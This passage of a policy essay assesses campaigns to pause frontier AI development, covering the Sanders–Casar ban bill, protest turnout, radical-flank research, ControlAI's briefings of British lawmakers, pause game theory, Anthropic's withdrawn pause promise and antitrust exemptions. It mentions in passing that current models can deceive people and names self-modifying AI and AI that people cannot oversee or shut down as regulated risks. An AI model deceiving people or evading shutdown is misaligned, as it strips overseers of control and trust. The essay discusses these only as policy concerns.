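*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, justifies the bill with an argument close to the one-vote argument. Sanders said that people in America and throughout the world, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must decide humanity's future. His office also listed past statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would stop or pause if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those statements. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, based on a company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

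The bill's definitions cover more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. If a court accepted Brockman's assessment, it could find that the ban covered a product already on sale.

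The bill would also ban systems that show "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Regulators could look for these abilities before anyone finishes building a superintelligence. But today's models can already deceive people, and Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, so much of its effect would depend on how officials interpret it.

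That would give the public only very indirect influence over the decision. Voters would elect legislators, legislators would create a department, and the department would decide when the pause ends, with advice from a board of AI experts, some of whom would probably have worked at the labs. Democracies handle most technical subjects this way, but the industry's knowledge would still reach the department through the advisory board, even if industry executives had no seat.

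Under the bill, America would pause first and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Anyone who fears that China would not pause has the same objection.

Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. There is no sign that either chamber has taken it up. Some natural allies also held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. On the day Sanders first announced his plan, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced an alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would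 have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that these would be voluntary.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. These endorsements are hard to reconcile with Elmore's account of access, which suggests that people on a lab's payroll would stay silent. They fit the one-vote view fairly well, because Cerón Uribe and Scholz backed a public law as individuals and asked for no special say in it.

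### Small crowds

A movement that claims to speak for the public looks weak when few people turn out. Eighteen organisations, including the Women's March and National Nurses United, partnered with Irreplaceable on the walkout, but only two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI. If each of the 50 sites had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200. The large organisations seem to have lent their names without bringing many of their members.

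Irreplaceable was two months old at the time, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had been organising for about two years before it filled Central Park. Money is also part of the explanation. Fournes attributes PauseAI's limited support to low reach rather than a bad reputation. He says the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 and that PauseAI has nowhere near that much. He adds that some prominent sympathisers, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a position in the middle. This explains the lack of famous supporters better than it explains low turnout at marches.

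Turnout is also a poor measure of some of this work. Humans in Control needs volunteers who are still active in 2028, and candidates who think they might lose votes over AI. Potential candidates for 2028 hurried to publish AI plans in September 2026. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced one, and Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both acted within weeks of the Anthropic resignation and the lab leaders' warnings, so organisers can't claim much credit. But politicians were plainly looking for voters who care about AI, and a group that can mobilise them in an early primary state may not need a million people at a rally.

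### Mixed grievances

The other common objection is that the people who do turn up are angry about different things. In San Francisco, a sign reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" appeared next to "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Irreplaceable's slogan for the walkout put careers, backyards and privacy alongside lives. PauseAI campaigns on extinction, but its supporters have a similar mixture of concerns. One PauseAI organiser, in the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

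*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100, though the study measured stated willingness rather than action. The essay also compares the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a proposed data centre in one small Pennsylvania town, where the project did not go ahead. The comparison is a bit unfair, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and a town can block a building on its own land but not a training run in another state. Still, both the study and the petition suggest that people act more readily against a harm they can picture.

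A broad movement attracts allies who would never join an AI safety group. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Some of the grievances also support one another. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has long distrusted technology companies, responded to lab leaders' calls for slower development with a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

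On the one-vote view, mixed motives do not weaken a movement. A voter who wants a pause to protect a job counts as much as one who fears extinction, and neither has to persuade the other. Mixed motives become a problem when a government offers to settle only some of the grievances. Better rules on data centres, or a law on children's safety, would satisfy some supporters while frontier training continued.

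Some of the demands may even conflict with a pause. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and Irreplaceable also wants the public to share in AI's economic gains. If such a fund held AI shares, every citizen would have a small financial reason to want the labs to keep running.

PauseAI's organisers try to deal with this by putting one demand first. They accept members with other worries, but they keep extinction as the core message when they talk to politicians and journalists. If somebody raises data centres, they stick to the facts and then return to extinction. Irreplaceable has chosen a wider appeal, which will probably help it grow. It will also find it harder to refuse a partial offer, because some of its members will want to accept.

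## The case for doing both, or for working quietly with governments

Campaigners could leave talks and public pressure to different groups. Da Rui and Fournes favour a similar division of labour, although they mean talks with governments. They borrow their scheme from Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist, who thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once and tends to stall when one role is unfilled or dominates the others.

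Citizens, in Moyer's sense, understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes count science communicators and experts such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as citizens. Change agents organise concerned people so that politicians notice them. Reformers brief officials and draft policy, as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. Rebels, acting from the margins, use defiance to force the issue onto the public agenda.

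Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI a change agent, though most people would probably call it a rebel because it marches. They base this on the purpose of the marches, which is to show how many people care and how serious they are. They leave the rebel role to groups that build on general hostility to AI. They think the movement needs radicals to widen the range of acceptable policies, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, which rules out some of the likeliest candidates. They admit that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb, and they offer no test of it.

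None of the four roles involves bargaining with a company. The same goes for the conditions that da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
3. enough political will in several major powers that staying out becomes unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework ready to put into effect
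5. the capacity to turn a sudden opening, almost certainly some dramatic event, into political action

PauseAI works mainly on the first, third and fifth, and leaves the second and fourth mostly to experts and policy organisations. A chief executive who called for a pause would help with the second, but the plan doesn't depend on one doing so.

The fifth condition is the hardest to prepare for. By mid-2026 PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the briefing helped them explain the issue to people they knew, which is much less than persuading a government to act. The surge of attention in September 2026 was a much bigger opportunity, but it came when PauseAI was about to run out of money.

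### Pressure outside, deals inside

Holly Elmore proposed a different division of labour in 2023, one that includes bargaining with companies. She placed tactics on a spectrum from the inside game (working within the system you want to change) to the outside game (pressuring it from outside). Her model was animal advocacy. The Humane League campaigns for welfare commitments from food companies and also holds protests. Direct Action Everywhere might break into a factory farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. Elmore argued that a meat company is more willing to make a voluntary commitment when the alternative is worse.

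She thought AI safety had almost nobody pressing companies from outside. With enough public pressure, she suggested, companies might beg for evaluations from the Alignment Research Center, which tested models for dangerous abilities. Three years later Amodei and Altman did offer outside evaluators standing access. But they made the offer after a serious accident and a much-publicised resignation, so it's weak evidence that protesters can create such pressure themselves.

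On this view, PauseAI US can make Anthropic more willing to negotiate with a more moderate group, without ever negotiating with Anthropic itself. But a company usually makes concessions to relieve pressure, and a moderate group can't promise that the radicals will stop campaigning. The strategy also needs trustworthy insiders, and Elmore's distrust of anyone with ties to the labs leaves few candidates.

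### What radical flanks do for moderates

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. It can be positive, if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the public lumps them together.

The idea comes from research on American civil rights groups. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argued that growing black radicalism helped the mainstream organisations. He tracked the outside income of seven groups from 1952 to 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, generally lost income after 1965. White donors seemed to choose the moderates over the radicals rather than abandon the cause.

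The data are poor, though. Morgan (1990) pointed out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that Haines had to estimate or do without 46% of the income figures. Haines also had no comparison group, and donors might have given more to moderates in those years simply because civil rights had become a popular cause.

Experiments can deal with that problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one in which 1,116 Americans read about animal rights groups and one in which 1,656 read about climate groups. Each participant first read about one group, whose goals and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, for example, the group wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or over 15 years, and it either held peaceful marches or damaged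 company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second, moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderates was 5.25 on a 7-point scale, against 5.01 when the first group had been peaceful. In the climate experiment, their average support was 73 out of 100, against 69. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also lowered support for the first group by nearly a full point, about four times what the moderates gained.

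Radical goals, by contrast, had no consistent effect on support for moderate groups. This is a problem for PauseAI US, which hopes that demanding a treaty will make milder measures look acceptable. Simpson and colleagues measured support for groups, and the effect on what politicians feel safe proposing may be different. But they found no reason to think that a bold demand, made through ordinary marches and letters, makes groups with modest demands more popular.

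Social Change Lab, a protest research group, surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

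Much of that rise may have had other causes, because a United Nations climate conference was in the news during the same fortnight. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with only 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by about a fifth of a point. By a rough calculation, the protest therefore accounts for about a third of a small rise. Greater awareness was not associated with more support for climate policies. If anything, people who initially had little sympathy for environmental groups moved slightly against such policies, though that trend was weak.

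*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with invented newspaper articles. Among 485 people reading about a British campaign over university catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Among 455 people reading about an American campaign against fracking, the effect was lower support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

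Radical tactics can also damage the cause itself. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes as varied as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Simpson and colleagues looked for a drop in support for the wider cause and found none. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) concluded in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that three years of disruption had not turned the British public or policymakers against net zero policies. They were less sure about its effect on support for the climate movement and on repression. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison.

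A radical flank seems most likely to help moderates when the public can see that the two groups are separate and behave differently. Simpson and colleagues suspect that moderates gain more if they openly distance themselves from the radicals, and that they may lose if opponents convince people that the groups are the same. They also caution that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other.

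The movement against AI development is badly placed to benefit. It is small, few people could tell its groups apart, and the man police arrested over the attack on Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's server. Opponents could easily conflate the peaceful groups with the violent fringe. Nor is this a case for violence. Even setting ethics aside, a gain of a quarter of a point on a survey would be too small to justify it.

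### The case for quiet diplomacy

Other people worried about AI would rather have experts persuade officials in private, with no mass movement. People with this view rarely write manifestos, so their case comes mostly from remarks in online discussions.

Part of the case is about credibility. One LessWrong commenter was glad that PauseAI existed, but thought that asking for a pause uses up political capital even if you are willing to settle for less. Opponents can quote the demand and say that safety advocates want to give up America's technological lead, or bomb data centres. A request for basic reporting and transparency is much harder to attack. But the commenter also recalled how much lying there had been about SB 1047, the Californian safety bill, which asked for far less than a pause and still failed. If opponents will misrepresent modest bills too, asking for less protects advocates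 less than this argument assumes.

Public campaigning also risks polarising the issue. In 2023 Elmore herself described a nightmare in which Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI" and his opponents overnight start to identify with those who want to speed it up. Trump instead came out against an AI treaty, and the best-known bill for a ban came from two politicians on the left, so the risk now is that Republicans will treat a pause as a left-wing cause. Elmore argued that AI would become partisan whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. Private diplomacy can't keep AI out of politics once presidents are giving speeches about it, but it may spare individual officials from having to take sides in public.

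One argument for working privately is that a public movement can be co-opted, gaining recognition or access while its aims are dropped or turned to its opponent's use. A LessWrong user passed on this worry from a private group chat, without fully sharing it. The worry is that amateurs will rouse widespread public anger and more skilled political operators will then take it over. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect Americans from the railroads but arguably ended up helping the railroads suppress competition. In the AI version, the companies would set up a consortium to regulate themselves, get it a place on the panel that decides which research may go ahead, and then block everyone's research except their own. On this view, a private effort is somewhat protected because it has no mass following for others to redirect.

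That outcome would be the worst kind of seat at the table. Da Rui replied that a precise demand, a firm structure and members who expect such tricks would make a movement hard to capture. It's also doubtful that privacy protects anyone, since companies are good at private meetings and have the money to hold many of them.

Quiet diplomacy has a precedent in human cloning. Its critics Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments reached international agreement against cloning without a strong constituency demanding it, but they argue that companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI. That seems right, since hardly anyone stood to make much money from human cloning.

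### ControlAI in the British Parliament

The nearest working example of private persuasion is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. It began with almost no public pressure, but it isn't very quiet, because it asks each politician to sign a public statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The statement also calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes giving 140 introductory briefings for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. Her team had no contacts in Parliament and wrote to strangers.

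Staffers and MPs warned her at the outset that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. This is decent evidence against the credibility argument, at least in Britain, although a call for regulation is easier to sign than a call for a pause.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 signatories by May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only about three staff worked on the campaign directly, and they won over nearly half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters. The report compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judges it among the fastest and most efficient. lgonza belongs to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and discloses this.

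The comparison favours briefings less than it first appears to. ControlAI signed up about 31 parliamentarians a year for each member of its parliamentary staff. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that works through pressure from constituents, signed up about 45 a year in total with one or two such staff, so its rate per staff member was roughly similar, though it also had many volunteers and a much more familiar cause. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005, ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has not yet won a law.

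It does have activity in Parliament to point to. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March the MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel then introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But the government opposes the ban, and Sobel introduced the bill as an individual member. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

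The people who can change government policy mostly hear from the industry. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. ControlAI has been lobbying backbenchers, so its record is little evidence of whether private lobbying can persuade ministers.

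### The politician who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes use an invented story to make their main objection to relying on briefings. An expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament, who is more or less convinced but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever written to her about AI. They say an actual member, Saskia Bricmont, told PauseAI in February 2026 that she agreed with the story and needed more public support. In Australia, an MP's staffer claimed to a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised the subject.

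Fournes, who used to work in finance, thinks politicians behave like fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does but go out of business if they lose it alone. A visible movement makes it safer for a politician to speak up, because if she turns out to be wrong, she won't be the only one.

But in Britain, fellow politicians supplied much of that safety. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce her to colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from constituents directly produced only five to ten of the 125 signatures. ControlAI gives the public more credit. García Martínez says the emails made the issue more prominent among MPs, and ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers back its campaign partly because of "thousands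 of messages from people like you". ControlAI has a reason to say so, because it wants more people to write, but an email can also make an MP more willing to accept a meeting even if it doesn't produce a signature by itself.

A persuaded politician without voters behind her can still sign statements, speak in debates, recruit colleagues and propose a law. But she can't easily make a government side with her over an industry it wants to attract, and a treaty requires governments to agree. The British case suggests starting with briefings and building support among voters before asking for anything politically difficult.

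### One organisation or several

ControlAI already does both, since it briefs lawmakers and has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people. PauseAI, which focuses more on mobilising the public, does too. Its German chapter has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag, and da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI sometimes briefs politicians itself when that is easy to arrange, though they don't consider it the core of its work. Lawful pressure is compatible with polite briefings, and an MP who gets letters from voters and a visit from an expert in the same week probably won't mind that the same group arranged both.

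Disruption, however, should be left to a separate organisation if moderates gain from radicals only when the public sees them as two groups. A single organisation that both blocks roads and briefs ministers would then be harmed by the disruption without gaining from it. Campaigners who want to condemn lab staff should also belong to a different organisation from those who want to recruit them, because a group can't invite engineers to confide in it while its leader calls them sellouts.

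Legal separation won't be enough if nobody notices it. Before the September 2026 split, a commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay said that anything either PauseAI or PauseAI US did would reflect on the other, and that disclaimers would not solve this without a change of name.

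## Can AI companies keep a promise to slow down?

Negotiating with AI companies is only as useful as the promises those companies can keep, whichever organisation negotiates. An executive might promise in good faith to slow down and still fail to do so, because competitors could take the customers, staff and investors of a company that stops.

### Two companies and a pause

Scoring the outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma shows how strong an agreement between AI companies would have to be. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between pausing and racing. The scores here are invented and represent how much each company values an outcome, counting profit, influence and safety together. A's score comes first.

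| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, which gives each 6 points, to a race, which gives each 3. But if B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 9 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 3 by racing. A gains three points by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 points instead of 6. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so each company still does better by racing.

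A penalty of 4 points for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the competitor does. Racing against a paused competitor would bring 5 points, compared with 6 for pausing, and racing against another racer would bring −1, compared with 0 for pausing. But if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the expected fine is 2 points, and a company still does better by racing. A 4-point fine deters racing only if inspectors catch more than 75% of violations, while a 10-point fine does so at anything above 30%.

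Quick, reliable checking can deter cheating even without a fine. If the scores are monthly and the pause is meant to last a year, a company that keeps to the pause collects 72 points. A company that races in secret from the start collects 9 points a month until its competitor finds out and starts racing too, and 3 a month after that. If the competitor finds out after one month, the cheating company ends the year with 42 points. It comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than six months.

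This calculation rests on two assumptions that favour the pause. The first is that the pause has no fixed end date. If it had one, nobody would have time to retaliate in the last month, so each company would have a reason to cheat then. A company that expected this would have a reason to cheat a month earlier. The second assumption is that the honest company can catch up. If a few months of secret work could produce a system that wins the race, the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter a company from cheating.

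Executives may also value racing alone less than these numbers suggest. If they value it at less than 6, the labs are in an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to pause if the others do, and trust could sustain a pause without fines.

### What became of earlier promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and publish frameworks for staying below them. In the extreme case, if a company couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Four more companies signed later. The commitments contained no penalty for breaking them.

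Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, but they rate only the plans, not whether companies followed them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept an earlier set of promises from 2023. Companies scored a little over half on average, but only 17% on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The researchers could see only public information, so some companies may have done more than they got credit for.

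The most public accusation of a broken promise came in August 2025, when PauseAI organised an open letter to Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published a safety report only weeks later, with little detail about outside testing. The signatories said this broke the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME magazine that it was fulfilling them, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. But it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

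The Seoul text set no deadline for safety reports and appointed nobody to settle disputes, so Google could deny breaking its promise without disputing the dates. Campaigners who negotiate a promise should therefore care at least as much about who decides whether a company has broken it as about how ambitious it is.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made a more explicit promise than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

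On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic explained, as the table would predict, that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

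Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds it had expected to be clear turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models came out before they ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

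Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. Anthropic can reply that it changed the policy openly, before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless competitors moved ahead. That is more honest than breaking the promise in secret, but somebody who had relied on the promise would be no better off.

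Anthropic's old policy still had some value. It pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic says the burden of the safeguards it adopted unilaterally was reasonable. It kept the promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it when it expected the burden to grow, which is roughly what campaigners should expect from any company.

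Anthropic retained two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its precautions match theirs. This second promise resembles the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants, but it depends on competitors being safe rather than on their stopping.

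Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that most worries people who want a pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and its board can change the policy. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers' reasons included Anthropic's February decision to withdraw its promise to pause. According to the Center's newsletter, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic had already defended the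 February decision by arguing that a careful company which stops alone lets careless ones take the lead. That is a reason to drop the pause, but it doesn't justify a company that fears self-improving AI trying to build it first. For that, Anthropic must also claim that it would handle such a system better than its competitors, which many of the signatories evidently doubt.

### When companies did hold back

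Companies sometimes slow down without having promised to. In 2026 Anthropic limited a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, to trusted partners so that they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group, at the US government's request. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes both releases. Other examples are OpenAI's partial halt after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's postponed training run.

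These cases show that a frontier lab can accept some delay and survive. But restricting Mythos was not only cautious; it also served Anthropic's own interests, because a wide release would have made it easier for competitors to copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. White House official Michael Kratsios says the Chinese company Moonshot did this to Anthropic's more restricted Fable model anyway. Limiting a release also doesn't stop a company from training its next model.

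This distinction became more important in November 2026, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

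Anthropic is right about internal use. A lab that never sells its best model can still use it to help build a better one, and the public would know less about it. Campaigners who win a promise to delay releases might therefore slow down products without slowing the race to build better models. A useful promise has to cover training and internal use as well.

### Whether competitors may legally agree to slow down

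A company that decides by itself to delay a model isn't conspiring with anyone, but competitors who agree on a delay may be breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements that suppress competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

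Just Security's article warns that a joint delay could resemble a restriction on output and so be illegal *per se*. Safety arguments tend to fail even under the more lenient rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members and claimed that the ban protected the public from shoddy work. The Court held that nobody could defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that defended a slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

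Some lawyers are less pessimistic. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this and published their answers anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several thought existing law was already enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel.

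Even so, uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from cooperating. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, a way of copying a competitor's model. The labs badly want to stop this copying, so if they won't discuss that, they are unlikely to discuss a pause. However, companies have an interest in blaming the law for their reluctance, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

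A lawsuit followed within days of the lab leaders' calls for a slower pace in September 2026. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. A plaintiff could also argue that the matching promises Stop the AI Race wants from chief executives amount to an agreement.

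### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would remove much of this risk, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, under these conditions:

- their exclusive purpose must be to reduce a risk on the bill's list, which includes AI that people cannot oversee or shut down and some kinds of self-improving AI
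- they must first give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of the planned restriction
- if somebody sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith
- the Justice Department can still ask a court to stop them if the delay would probably increase the listed risks overall

A joint pause on frontier training could qualify for the exemption, but the exemption would only permit companies to agree to one. It contains no fine for a company that abandons the agreement, so in the two-company example A and B could talk, but their scores would stay the same. It would also require the government to withhold the companies' notices from the public. That ought to bother anyone who thinks the public should decide, because voters might never learn what the companies had agreed to or which danger had prompted the agreement.

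The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. It says the bill would not permit practices such as price-fixing and dividing up markets, but in the bill itself that explicit limit applies only to the clause on sharing information. For agreements to delay, the protection against abuse is the requirement that they be made exclusively for safety.

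The Trump administration has been hostile to the companies' requests. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion, and he suspected the companies of wanting protection from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The title of a Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports the same complaint. Critics of corporate power agree, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

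They have a point, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies would help those companies stay ahead. A treaty-based pause could have the same effect, though, so this is more a reason for public supervision of a slowdown than a reason against one.

Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance, which is easier to revise than a statute. One of them warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But guidance wouldn't protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law, as an article in Just Security points out. (The article is by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised on the Schiff–Banks bill and supports it.) In 2014 the agencies issued guidance to reassure companies that were afraid to share information about cyberattacks, and Congress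 still found it necessary to pass an exemption the next year.

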